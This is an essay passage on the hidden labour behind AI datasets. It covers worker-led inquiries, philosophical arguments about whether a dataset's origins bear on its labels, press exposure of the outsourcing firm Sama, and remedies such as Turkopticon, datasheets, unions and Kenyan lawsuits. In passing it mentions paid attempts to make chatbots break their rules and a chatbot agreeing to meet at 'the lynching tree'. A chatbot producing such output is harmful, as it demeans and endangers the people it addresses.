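
### Workers who research their own workplaces

In all of these studies except the African one, outsiders chose most of the questions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, data workers choose the questions, investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli traces the project to her years of fieldwork, including meetings with Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones.

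Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. It is modelled on a 100-question questionnaire that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. Between 2023 and 2025 the organisers recruited 25 data workers from ten countries, trained them in research methods and paid them €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work. Each person or group chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues, and decided how to present the results. Local lawyers checked each piece before publication. Germany's research ministry and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where several of the organisers work, funded the project.

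The 21 resulting works include comics, films, podcasts and written reports. Three Facebook and Instagram content moderators in Germany adapted Marx's questions and interviewed their colleagues for a podcast, with voices distorted so that their employer would not recognise them. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator in Nairobi, collected accounts of violence against migrant women whose visas depended on their jobs. Alexis Chávez wrote about Mechanical Turk workers whom Amazon pays in gift cards.

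This method is good at finding out that something happens, because a colleague knows which questions to ask, speaks the right language and can reach people who would not trust a visiting academic. An outside researcher might never have thought to ask about gift cards.

The method is poor at showing how common anything is. The organisers accepted only workers who already had some involvement in organising, partly because such people know how to handle the risks, so contented or indifferent workers had little chance of taking part. The researchers also chose their own topics, and the necessary anonymity makes some accounts hard to check. Miceli and colleagues report that one participant supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, and that the organisers wondered whether a method descended from Marx could accommodate such views. It needs to accommodate them if it is to produce knowledge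 about workers as they are.

The studies are also less independent of each other than they look. Miceli wrote the dispositif study with Posada and now leads the Inquiry. Alex Hanna co-wrote both the ImageNet genealogy and the paper on the Inquiry's method. Four of the five union members who co-wrote the African study also made pieces for the Inquiry. When these sources agree about conditions at Sama, for example, they partly repeat the testimony of the same people. The Egyptian survey is a more useful check because its researchers recruited strangers through the platforms. It also found low and unreliable incomes.

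### Specialists and automated labelling

ImageNet's workers clicked on pictures of cats, but many data workers now write model answers, compare a chatbot's replies or try to make it misbehave. Companies recruit people with advanced degrees for some of this work. Higher qualifications do not always bring better treatment. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that "even as a scientist, it's hard". Her employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology, she said, then gave them the same tasks and pay as everyone else.

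Raters may also have to judge answers they do not understand. Until late 2024, Google encouraged them to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge. It then told them to rate the parts they could follow.

Paying by the task can also work badly for this kind of labour. A former worker for the platform Outlier had two hours to make a chatbot break its rules and was paid only if it did. As models become harder to trick, more of these attempts will presumably fail, so workers on such terms would earn less for the same work.

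Models also do some of the labelling and checking. An American worker described rating an AI system that was used to rate AI. Another, Andrew Lauzon, said that raters working on Google's models were told to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they did not know something, because independent research took too long. A rating recorded as a human judgement may therefore include Gemini's assessment of its own answer.

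He mentions that Sama has launched a bulk annotation tool that it says will reduce human effort by 80%, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has reorganised its data teams for efficiency. She doubts that automation can replace annotators, because models lack cultural intuition and a sense of responsibility. Zhang Na's story shows that she takes responsibility for her labels, but He does not test whether a model would have labelled the road less accurately. He suggests, more practically, that models filter out the most disturbing material before anyone sees or hears it.

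Some work has moved or disappeared from particular places. In March 2024 the platform Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts, according to Mophat Okinyi's piece for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Two of the African survey's co-authors lost their jobs at Sama when another contractor, Majorel, took over their moderation project. New kinds of work have also appeared. Recent inquiries by Kenyan workers cover people who hold emotional conversations with users who believe they are talking to a machine, and people whom companies ask for photographs of their feet.

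It is harder to say whether the total amount of human labour has shrunk. In the African study, 83% of respondents were unemployed, but former workers may have felt freer to answer than current ones. None of the three surveys collected answers after July 2025, and none repeated an earlier survey of the same workforce. The African study maps 17 firms with operations in 43 countries, but it lists one of them, Africashore, as having over three million employees, which must be a mistake.

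Secrecy makes a reliable count difficult. In the African survey, 42 of 63 people complained of strict confidentiality agreements. Some firms describe themselves only as call centres and employ annotators as "customer service representatives", so a count of annotators would miss them. In the United States, Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, which hires some of its raters through at least seven other companies. The surveys show that the work is secret, but they don't show that it has become more secret.

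Even if Sama's tool does cut the human effort per label by 80%, the total hours of human work will fall only if clients order less than five times as many labels as before, and the companies do not publish how many they order.

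## Whether a dataset's origins count against it

Juan, the Venezuelan annotator whose platform banned him twice, lost at least a week's earnings. That is a good reason to think the platform owes him money, but whether it is also a reason to distrust his labels is a separate question. People who criticise a dataset by telling its history sometimes conflate the two.

### The genetic fallacy

Someone commits the genetic fallacy when they reject something merely because of where it came from. The reference chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the mistake as drawing a conclusion from origin alone, and allows that knowing the origin may still be informative.

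In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan gives an example from the ancient Greek poet Xenophanes. He said that people imagine gods with human bodies because they are human, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that look like horses. This does not show that the gods lack human bodies, since a guess made out of vanity can still be correct, but most readers feel that it damages Greek religion.

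Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a similar line between how someone arrived at a theory and whether the theory is justified. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

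Yet origins sometimes matter. Someone who believes it is noon only because a clock shows noon should become less confident on learning that the clock stopped last week, although it may well be noon. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes a legitimate form of such reasoning, which infers how likely a belief is to be true from the best explanation of why people hold it. If five strangers who cannot communicate all read a scrawl as a 7, the best explanation is probably that it is a 7. Klement adds that further facts about origins can defeat this kind of argument. If the five were copying from a shared guide, the guide could explain their agreement whether or not the scrawl is a 7.

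### Three arguments from history

A genealogist might write that low-paid strangers sorted photographs at fifty a minute into categories that nobody had to use. That sentence suggests three complaints, and each needs its own premises.

The epistemic argument is about trust.

1. The process that produced the labels would have produced the same ones whether or not they were right.
2. If so, the fact that the process produced a label is no evidence that the label is right.
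3. Users have no other evidence for the labels.
4. So users should trust the labels less than they do.

This avoids the genetic fallacy because it does not conclude that any label is wrong. Srinivasan calls the underlying charge "alethic indifference", meaning that people have no independent reason to think a process tends towards the truth.

Indifference comes in degrees. Only 4% of the pictures that ImageNet's searches returned for walruses showed a walrus. Suppose a bored worker accepts nine pictures in ten without looking. A picture that this worker accepts still has a 4% chance of showing a walrus. Now suppose a better worker accepts 90% of the walruses and 10% of everything else. The chance that an accepted picture shows a walrus is then

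(0.9 × 0.04) ÷ (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.96) = 27%.

If three such workers independently accept the picture, the chance rises to 97%. So a critic needs more than evidence that individual workers were careless to show that the finished labels are poor.

The moral argument is about debts.

1. Somebody wronged the workers who made the labels, for example by withholding their pay.
2. People who benefit from a wrong owe something to those who suffered it, even if they did not commit it.
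3. The dataset's owners and users benefit from this wrong.
4. So they owe the workers something.

Premise 2 is plausible for a company that knew about the cheating, but much less so for a student who downloads a free copy years later. Premise 3 may fail if the workers would have produced the same labels for full pay, because users would then benefit from the labels but not necessarily from the cheating. The clearest gain from the cheating is the money saved, which went to whoever kept the wages.

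The argument from contingency is about change.

1. The dataset took its form through choices and accidents that could have gone differently.
2. If people could have made a thing differently, they can change it now.
3. So people can change the dataset.

Premise 2 is false as stated. ImageNet's makers removed most of its categories of people, but hardly any model builders switched to the new version. A change that would have been easy in 2008 may be very hard once thousands of people have built on the dataset.

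Premise 1 has limits too. Koopman (2014), in *Genealogy, Methodology, & Normativity beyond Transcendentality*, points out that Foucault showed how certain accidents came to look necessary, but never claimed that everything that looks necessary is an accident. For instance, any fixed list of labels will leave something out, whatever its history. Srinivasan, following the feminist writer Shulamith Firestone, also warns against confusing the natural with the necessary. Short sight is natural, but an optician can correct it. "De-naturalising" a dataset, as Denton and colleagues hoped to do, is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for changing it.

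### An accurate dataset made by cheated workers

A hypothetical company has three people label each of 100,000 photographs of road signs, promising them two cents a label. When they finish, it closes their accounts and pays nobody. Later, an independent team visits 1,000 of the signs, chosen at random, and finds four wrong labels.

The epistemic argument fails here. Users now have other evidence, which suggests that at most about 1% of the labels in the whole collection are wrong. The workers learned that they had been cheated only after they had finished, so the cheating can hardly have made them careless. If they had expected to be cheated, an engineer would have had a reason to worry before the visit. She could have used the history to decide which dataset to check first, but the result of the check would still have outweighed the history.

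The moral argument still holds, because the company owes its workers $6,000 in wages and would owe the same if half the labels were wrong. When applied to the company, the argument does not need the disputed premise about people who merely benefit, because the company committed the wrong itself.

The failure to pay was contingent, since the company could easily have paid. But the dataset would then have been exactly the same, so this fact gives nobody a reason to alter the labels, though it is a reason to run the next project differently.

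### A poor dataset made by well-paid workers

A hypothetical firm pays twenty people $40 an hour, with holidays and sick leave, to mark 50,000 anonymous product reviews as "sincere" or "insincere". The workers see only the text. "Sincere" is ticked by default, and they change it when a review seems odd. When the firm shows them the same reviews a month later, their answers match their earlier ones no more often than chance would predict.

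The epistemic argument succeeds in this case, and the good wages don't weaken it. They might even mislead a buyer who takes fair treatment as a sign of quality.

The moral argument fails because nobody has wronged the workers. If a website deletes a shopper's honest review, the shopper may have a serious complaint, but it is about what the website did with the labels, not how the firm treated its staff.

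The argument from contingency partly holds, because the firm could have left the box unticked. But if nobody can tell from a review's text whether its author was sincere, a better form would only have produced different guesses. The firm would have done better to ask another question, such as whether the reviewer had bought the product.

Real datasets are less clear-cut than either invented example, because mistreating workers can itself cause errors. The Venezuelan platforms' bans, for example, harmed workers and also made the labels less reliable by pushing people to match the majority. A genealogist can use such facts about labour to argue that a dataset is unreliable, but has to show that the working conditions affected the labels, which low pay alone does not establish.

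### When nobody can visit the sign

The check on the road signs was possible because the signs were still there. No similar check can settle whether a remark is offensive, and Srinivasan doubts that the epistemic argument works for such beliefs.

Srinivasan considers what she thinks is the best version of the argument from a belief's origins. On this view, a belief counts as knowledge only if the person formed it by a safe method, one that could not easily have led to a false belief. A critic might say that her feminism is unsafe because a different education would have given her different views. She would reply that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, not to believe whatever she was taught. The critic would answer that she considers this method better only because she already accepts feminism. Srinivasan concludes that neither side can describe the method neutrally, so the critic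 assumes what he was supposed to prove. His argument may also undermine itself, because philosophers' belief in the safety rule depends on where they studied. She notes that this belief is much more common among people trained recently at Oxford.

This pattern appears in the chatbot conversations that a company's experts judged unsafe but most of the crowd judged safe. A defender of the experts would say that they apply trained judgement, while a critic would say that they have absorbed their employer's caution. Nobody can decide which description is right without already having a view about which conversations were unsafe.

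Srinivasan argues that the critic still achieves something, because people who keep their beliefs under this kind of attack must suppose that their background happened to put them in touch with the truth. She calls this genealogical luck. They may be right. She knows that the appearance of design in nature is misleading partly because she was born after Darwin. She also thinks it matters who claims such luck. She is much less troubled when Black women say that their position lets them notice things about race and gender that others miss than when governments claim superior values before a war. Black raters called a chatbot's agreement to meet at "the lynching tree" unsafe much more often than White raters did. They may have noticed something that others missed, in which case the origins of a label can count in its favour.

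Srinivasan's pessimism seems right about deep moral disagreement, but some subjective labels can still be shown to be unreliable. The imaginary review firm's staff contradicted themselves, and a critic can point this out without knowing which reviews were sincere. A critic can also point out that labels change with the order of the buttons. Inconsistencies like these show that a process is unreliable by anybody's standards, though their absence would not show that an annotator is right.

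### Asking what a category does

Srinivasan herself proposes that a genealogy can do more than raise doubts about whether a belief is true. She reads Nietzsche and Foucault as mainly interested in what beliefs and concepts do, including whose power they support and what kinds of person they help to create. Her modern example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights helped to legitimise Western intervention and allowed inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why the vocabulary of human rights succeeded, not blaming human rights for anything.

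What a dataset is for can matter even when its labels are accurate and the workers who made them were well paid. Suppose a police force pays generously for perfect labels of people's ethnicity from photographs. All the important objections would concern the purpose of the labels.

A genealogy can also show which people and institutions put a category in place, and so suggest how others might replace it. Srinivasan calls this "worldmaking", changing the world by changing how people represent it. When campaigners replace "prostitute" with "sex worker", for example, it becomes natural to ask about labour rights. The term "data worker" does something similar for people whom papers had called "the crowd". Srinivasan acknowledges that a new description has to win acceptance from others, including people whose interests it threatens, and that powerful institutions are good at adopting new words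 while carrying on as before.

Her account calls for a historical explanation that genealogists of data have not fully given. To claim that a category survives because it serves somebody's power, they need to explain how its usefulness kept it in use. Srinivasan admits that this is difficult when nobody introduced the category for that purpose. ImageNet's category "snob" came from a dictionary project, and it probably lasted for years because nobody bothered to delete it.

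### The charge of missing norms

If a genealogist shows that a category serves the powerful and that people could replace it, we can still ask why they should. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1981) put this question to Foucault in *Foucault on Modern Power*, asking, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" She admired his history, but noted that he wrote of "domination" and called for resistance while setting aside the question of whether power is legitimate.

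Fraser tried several ways of making Foucault's position consistent. Foucault sometimes called his terms strategic, like those used to describe a battle. But a description of a battle gives nobody a reason to join either side, and Foucault refused even to say who the sides were. He might have had new moral standards, but she found no trace of them. Or he might have been relying on familiar ideas of dignity and autonomy, which she thought his readers would almost inevitably supply. In that case he contradicted himself, because he treated the liberal tradition behind those ideas as an instrument of domination.

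She also complained that Foucault called too many things power. All social practices constrain people, and many of these constraints make the practices possible. The same objection applies to writing about annotation. The rule that a Flickr caption must be under 100 characters constrains the writer, and so does a platform's rule that a banned worker forfeits unpaid earnings. Calling both rules exercises of power does not explain what is wrong with either.

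The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1986), in *The Genealogical Writing of History*, took up Fraser's question and named the fault "crypto-normativism", the use of values that one does not admit to. He added that Foucault's theory undermines itself. If claims to truth are only effects of power, so are the genealogist's, and nobody has a reason to prefer them to the claims they expose. Siding with people whose knowledge the experts had dismissed would not help either, because if they won they would set up a new hierarchy.

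Of the three arguments about datasets, the argument from contingency is the most vulnerable to this charge. Its conclusion is that people can change a dataset, which doesn't establish that they should. The moral argument is safe because its principle appears openly in premise 2, where anyone can dispute it. Denton and colleagues partly answer the charge by stating openly that they want affected people to be able to contest technical standards. They still need an argument for that aim, particularly where contestable labels would be slower or less accurate.

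### Replies on Foucault's behalf

Koopman (2009), in *Two uses of genealogy*, replies that Foucault never meant his histories as verdicts on the practices they describe. On his reading, the history of a practice may be relevant to whether it is justified but cannot settle the question. Nietzsche and Bernard Williams risked the genetic fallacy because they wanted to settle it with history. Foucault avoided the fallacy by not attempting this, and his readers can still bring moral commitments from elsewhere.

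In *On Possibilising Genealogy*, Daniele Lorenzini argues that this concedes too much to Fraser and Habermas. He points out that Foucault's histories are full of people who resisted, such as the Nu-pieds rebels in Normandy in 1639 and the women diagnosed as hysterics who fought their doctors' control over their bodies. A "possibilising" genealogy recovers such episodes and shows readers that they live under a later version of the same power, which makes them part of a "we" with those who resisted it earlier. He argues that belonging to this "we" commits readers to continuing the struggle in some form, though not to any particular plan.

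Lorenzini says neo-Nazis could not write a history of this kind about their own defeated predecessors, because their "we" would be fixed and would exclude others, whereas the "we" of a possibilising genealogy stays open. This answer rescues the theory but makes a large concession to Fraser. It uses openness as a standard to sort good resistance from bad, and Fraser had asked for just such a standard. A reader may also learn that other people fought something and feel no obligation to join in.

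The factual half of Lorenzini's idea is more useful, because it fixes a weakness in the argument from contingency. The staff of the Argentine firm Alamo organised and obtained permanent jobs with fixed salaries. This is far better evidence that an outsourcing firm can change than the claim that its history might have gone differently. The ImageNet study contains no comparable evidence about labellers.

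In the newest reply, *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) takes the missing standard from a January 1984 interview. Foucault accepted there that every society has relations of power, and said that people should conduct them "with a minimum of domination". By domination he meant, roughly, power so fixed that those under it can barely resist or reverse it. Freyenhagen distinguishes five complaints within the charge, and argues that a purely negative aim like this one is enough to guide criticism without a philosophical foundation.

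That is a workable standard for data work. It distinguishes the 100-character limit, which hardly dominates anyone, from a platform where even asking a question could get a worker banned. It gives a sceptic no reason to think domination is bad, but few people who design annotation projects are likely to defend domination.

### Could a genealogy vindicate a dataset?

A history might also count in a dataset's favour. Queloz (2020) argues in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons* that explaining how a practice began can give people reasons for or against it. He suggests looking at what the practice was for. If it arose because it met a need that people still have, its origin is a reason to keep it. The danger, which he calls "continuity failure", is that the original conditions may have gone. MNIST, for instance, met a need for a common test of programs that read handwriting, but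 it is of little use for comparing the best programs now that they get nearly every digit right.

Queloz's account in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* also includes the genealogist's audience. A history showing that MNIST served researchers well gives them a reason to value it, but it does not yet give one to a Maryland student who filled in 130 digits for them.

Even a sympathetic history may prove less than it seems to. *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) warns that vindicating genealogies are ambiguous about what they give people reasons for, and distinguishes justifying a thing from excusing it. The calculation that one person would need 19 years to check ImageNet's pictures helps to excuse a small team for turning to Mechanical Turk in 2008, but it does not justify relying on the same labels in 2026. Koopman similarly thinks that Williams's history of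 how people have told the truth does not establish that truth is valuable in itself.

A genealogist who wanted to vindicate a dataset would have to find a need that its present users share. The genealogist would also have to show that the labels depended on what was in the pictures, so that a different picture would probably have got a different label, and that someone had a real chance of catching mistakes. The workers must also have understood the terms, been able to refuse them and received what they were promised. Finally, the genealogist would have to show that the realistic alternatives at the time were worse, but not that the dataset was inevitable, so the abandoned plans matter as much as the one that succeeded.

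The reconstruction of MNIST meets some of these conditions, but it leaves out how the students came to take part. Yadav and Bottou also could not tell from the history alone whether the benchmark was sound, so they had to run programs on the unused test images they had recovered.

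## Whether being made visible helps the workers

A company that cheats its labellers owes them their wages whether or not anyone hears about it, but it may be more likely to pay if someone does. Much of the writing on hidden labour relies on the hope that exposing the work will inform the public, who will put pressure on the companies, which will then improve pay and conditions. Any of these steps can fail. Sama, the outsourcing firm that had employed most respondents to the African survey, is a good test because journalists have exposed conditions at its Nairobi office several times, and two of these exposures had very different results.

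### Two exposures of one firm

Publishing the facts does not guarantee that anyone learns them. Rashtchian and colleagues printed the price of the Flickr captions in 2010, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed. A TIME magazine report in February 2022 had more effect. It described the low pay and psychological injuries of people who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, and a few weeks later TIME reported that Sama was raising the moderators' pay by 30% to 50%.

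The moderators kept the higher pay for only about a year. Early in 2023 Sama decided to stop moderating content for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the moderators lost their jobs. Sama continued to label data for Meta's AI systems, according to WHIO, and that work led to another exposure.

According to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026), two Swedish newspapers reported on 27 February 2026 that Sama's staff were labelling personal footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Workers had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex. Futurism's *X-Rated Specs* quotes one of them as saying, "If you start asking questions, you are gone".

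Pressure followed within weeks, and Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation on 31 March, according to HapaKenya (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* also reports a British investigation and a class action lawsuit. But the Kenyan investigation is about privacy, so it may do more for the people in the footage than for the workers who had to watch it. Readers, too, can probably imagine being filmed in the bathroom more easily than labelling the footage for a living.

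Then Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama issued a redundancy notice covering 1,108 employees, after failing to persuade Meta to keep the work there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The workers got six days' notice, The Next Web reports. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Meta says it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, Sama rejects this, and a Kenyan workers' organisation says Meta did so because staff had spoken out. The timing fits the workers' explanation. Meta's explanation may be compatible with it, since a client could easily regard talking to journalists about its customers' footage as a failure to meet standards.

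By November 2026 Sama was winding down, as it announced in a letter to creditors (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Losing its contract with Meta presumably hurt it too, because the contract had supported a significant portion of its Nairobi operations. A company in liquidation may have little left to pay former workers who win in court, so what they receive depends heavily on whether Meta is also liable.

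Two episodes at one firm are too few to show how often exposure helps workers, but clothing and shoe factories provide better evidence. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s campaigns against brands such as Nike. Real wages rose much more at the firms campaigners targeted than at others, and the study found no significant loss of jobs overall, although smaller plants became more likely to close. Exposure can therefore help workers, but it may help annotators less, because a client can move annotation work out of Nairobi without moving any machinery.

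### The costs of being seen

In *Making Work Visible* (1995), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, observed that people far from a job tend to have a simple, stereotyped picture of it, and that good service work often goes unnoticed by those who benefit from it. She wanted the designers of office technology to learn how people really did their work. But she also argued that every description of work is an interpretation that serves somebody's purposes, so it matters who writes it and who gets to use it.

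Her point applies well to labelling. Suppose a researcher records in detail how an experienced annotator decides whether the cat in a blurred photo is Burmese. The annotator could use the description to argue that the job takes skill and deserves better pay. A manager could use it to set an hourly target for labelled images, and an engineer could turn it into instructions for a model that replaces the annotator. The team that listed nurses' work in Iowa left its definitions vague partly because it saw problems of this kind.

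Denton and colleagues warned in 2020 of a "visibility trap", but they were writing about the people whose data companies collect rather than workers. The phrase recalls Foucault's "Visibility is a trap", from *Discipline and Punish*. Foucault was describing the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could look into every cell, but the prisoners could never tell whether he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always was.

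The warning can reasonably be extended to data workers, whose employers already watch them closely. In allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026), a report from Radio France Internationale (RFI), Anthony Kimani of Kenya's Data Labelers Association describes heavy surveillance and demanding productivity targets at another outsourcing firm in Kenya. But he does not say that publicity caused the surveillance, and employers have an obvious motive to monitor workers anyway. Exposure could plausibly lead to closer monitoring, but there is considerably better evidence that it leads to lost contracts.

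Workers may also get recognition and nothing else. ImageNet's creators called their labellers heroes and thanked all 49,000 of them on a slide. Recognition is sometimes worth money, though. The Bangladeshi freelancers who could not show clients their finished projects might benefit more from the right to talk about their work than from public gratitude.

### Transparency and contestability

Denton and colleagues regard transparency as a necessary first step. Citing Mulligan and others, they call it a Pyrrhic victory to show people the inside of a system they cannot realistically change. They want contestability, which would let people engage critically with the system and build their own knowledge and values into it.

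The two bans on Juan, the Venezuelan annotator, illustrate the difference between knowing the reason for a decision and being able to contest it. If his platform had published the exact formula it used to score accuracy, he would have known why he had lost his earnings, but he would still have lost them. To contest a ban, he would have needed a way to send his evidence to someone with the power to restore his account and a duty to answer. He would also have needed to be able to complain safely.

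A system may be contestable by only some people. In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Denton and colleagues promise new avenues of contestation for "other researchers encountering the data", and in the conclusion they offer dataset makers a framework for questioning their own decisions before they collect anything. They also want to examine the politics of crowdworkers' labour, but they do not describe any procedure that a crowdworker could use. A professor might successfully challenge ImageNet's category "snob" while the workers who labelled its images still had no way to dispute a rejected task.

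### Ratings, forms and workshops

Researchers have tried several practical remedies, which differ mainly in who learns what about whom.

Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon in the late 2000s to let Mechanical Turk workers rate requesters, and they describe it in *Turkopticon* (2013). Amazon's site let requesters reject work without paying for it and choose workers by their approval rates, but gave workers little information about requesters. Turkopticon added other workers' scores to the page, showing how well a requester communicated, how generously and promptly it paid, and whether it rejected work fairly. The name is a pun on the panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch every prisoner, because the tool lets workers monitor requesters.

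Turkopticon is the best-supported of these remedies. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested it in two experiments. In the first, they did tasks for requesters with good and bad reputations, and found that effective wages were 40% higher with the good ones, because tasks took less time and rejections were rarer. In the second, they posted tasks themselves and found that a good reputation attracted workers faster. So the ratings were informative, and honest requesters benefited from them.

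Still, ratings mainly help workers choose between the requesters who are available. If there are too few good tasks, a worker who arrives late has to take a bad one or earn nothing. Turkopticon gave requesters a reason to behave better, but it did not give workers a right to payment or the power to make Amazon overturn a rejection.

Documentation informs a different audience. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is a list of questions for dataset makers to answer when they release their data. One question is who collected the data and how much they were paid. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), has more detailed questions about annotation, including how the makers chose annotators, what standard they used to set pay, and how annotators could communicate with them.

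A datasheet for Flickr30K would have let its users find the ten-cent payment without following three citations, but it would not have changed the payment. The dataset's makers write the answers, usually after the work is over, and a worker who disagrees with them has nowhere to say so. There seems to be no study showing that datasheets or *CrowdWorkSheets* have raised anyone's wages. They might do so indirectly, if a buyer or a conference refused data whose makers could not show that they had paid properly. The question in *CrowdWorkSheets* about communication is probably the most useful for workers, because a maker who has to describe a channel for complaints might decide to set one up.

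Participatory annotation gives the people who label the data a say in the categories. *Reimagining Data Work* describes how researchers built a dataset of news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. From December 2024 to October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part. They received a draft list of good and bad reporting practices, which they were free to change.

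Participants added a category for the passive voice when it excuses the perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language news. The researchers extended the task to photographs after people pointed out that images frame a story too. Translation caused trouble because one English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase people have long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers responded by holding separate workshops in Spanish and English, where people discussed articles from their own regions.

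Of the remedies described here, this one gave annotators the most influence over labels. On an ordinary platform, a worker who objected to a category would have had to use it or risk a low score. The payments were more conventional. Participants in the later workshops received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour session, or $100 if they led a group. Twenty-eight people then labelled articles on their own for a base payment of $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five. Someone who labelled four articles earned $10 for each, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most about $3.17 for each. The paper also thanks all the participants.

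The researchers worry about making the relationship too transactional. This worry makes sense when activists are helping with a cause they share, but a person who labels data to pay the rent might prefer a clear transaction. The workshops show that annotators can improve a set of categories when they know the subject and have time to argue, but it remains unclear whether a company would pay for such arguments about 14 million photographs.

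### Unions and courts

None of these remedies lets workers bargain collectively or get a court to order a company to pay them. Data workers have sought both through unions and lawsuits, especially in Kenya.

Richard Mathenge helped found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, after working at Sama for two years as an annotator and team leader. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary for the Data Workers' Inquiry, he says that conditions there led him and his colleagues to form the union. They wanted living wages, transparent pay, training and a role for unions. He hopes to show the world what happens behind the scenes and to persuade other workers that they can organise. The union has since helped to produce research, including the African survey, but it does not appear to have won a collective agreement with any of the companies.

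Former moderators were already in court by then. Daniel Motaung brought the first case in 2022, and 185 others followed in 2023. According to DW, they say they lost their jobs for trying to organise a union, and they want $1.6 billion in compensation. Legalbrief's *Lawsuit against Meta to proceed in Kenya* reports that they also accuse Majorel, the contractor that took over the moderation, of blacklisting them.

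The dispute so far has largely been about whether Kenyan courts can try Meta. Meta argued that they could not, because it was not based in the country. In April 2023 a labour court ruled that both Meta and Sama could stand trial. The two sides agreed to mediation that August, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but the talks collapsed in October. The Court of Appeal upheld the labour court's ruling in September 2024. A judge was due to give further rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed them, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026).

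*Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than a hundred former workers were still seeking accountability in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The moderators have won an important point of law, that a foreign client may have to answer in the country where a contractor does its work, but they are still waiting for compensation more than four years after the first case began.

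Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which started in early 2025, organises annotators as well as moderators. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then work a second job sending sexual messages to people who thought they were talking to a machine. Koebler reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) that Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. It is not clear that any employer has yet changed its terms as a result of its work.

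In September 2026 the association joined The Oversight Lab and the telecommunications branch of the CGT, a large French trade union confederation, in serving a formal notice on Teleperformance, a French company that has more than 400,000 employees worldwide and bought Majorel in 2023. The notice concerns the company's Kenyan subsidiary. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who heads The Oversight Lab, told RFI that the subsidiary recruits foreigners for their languages and tells the immigration authorities that they are coming for training. She says that they then don't complain for fear that the company will use their immigration status against them. Martial (2026) adds, in a socialist magazine article titled *Workers' internationalism in action*, that the company deducts social security contributions from wages but pays them late or not at all.

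The legal basis is a 2017 French law on the duty of vigilance, which Martial's translator calls the Duty of Care Act. It requires very large French companies to identify and prevent serious human rights violations in their operations, including those of subsidiaries abroad. Teleperformance has three months to act, until around the middle of December 2026, after which the organisations can go to court in France. The company did not respond to RFI's request for comment, so the allegations remain one side's account. RFI describes the notice as the first in Europe against a data company over a subsidiary. The notice avoids the question of jurisdiction that Kenyan courts have been dealing with for years, because nobody disputes that a French court can hear a case against a French company.

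The newest organisation, Data Workers United, is too new to have any results. It held its first meeting online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred people. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that its founders include workers from several countries, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Superrr, a Berlin organisation. A philanthropic fund from the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, pays for it. Over the next two years it plans to offer training and support for labour disputes, and it hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

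Workers at the meeting asked for more visibility, and one from the United States said they were the intelligence in AI but nobody saw them. When someone asked how to organise where no community existed, however, an experienced Venezuelan colleague advised them to start talking to other workers and collecting information. Star and Strauss had asked to whom work is visible. A union has to begin with workers who are visible to each other, and public attention can come later, when they are better able to survive it.

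### Did genealogists contribute?

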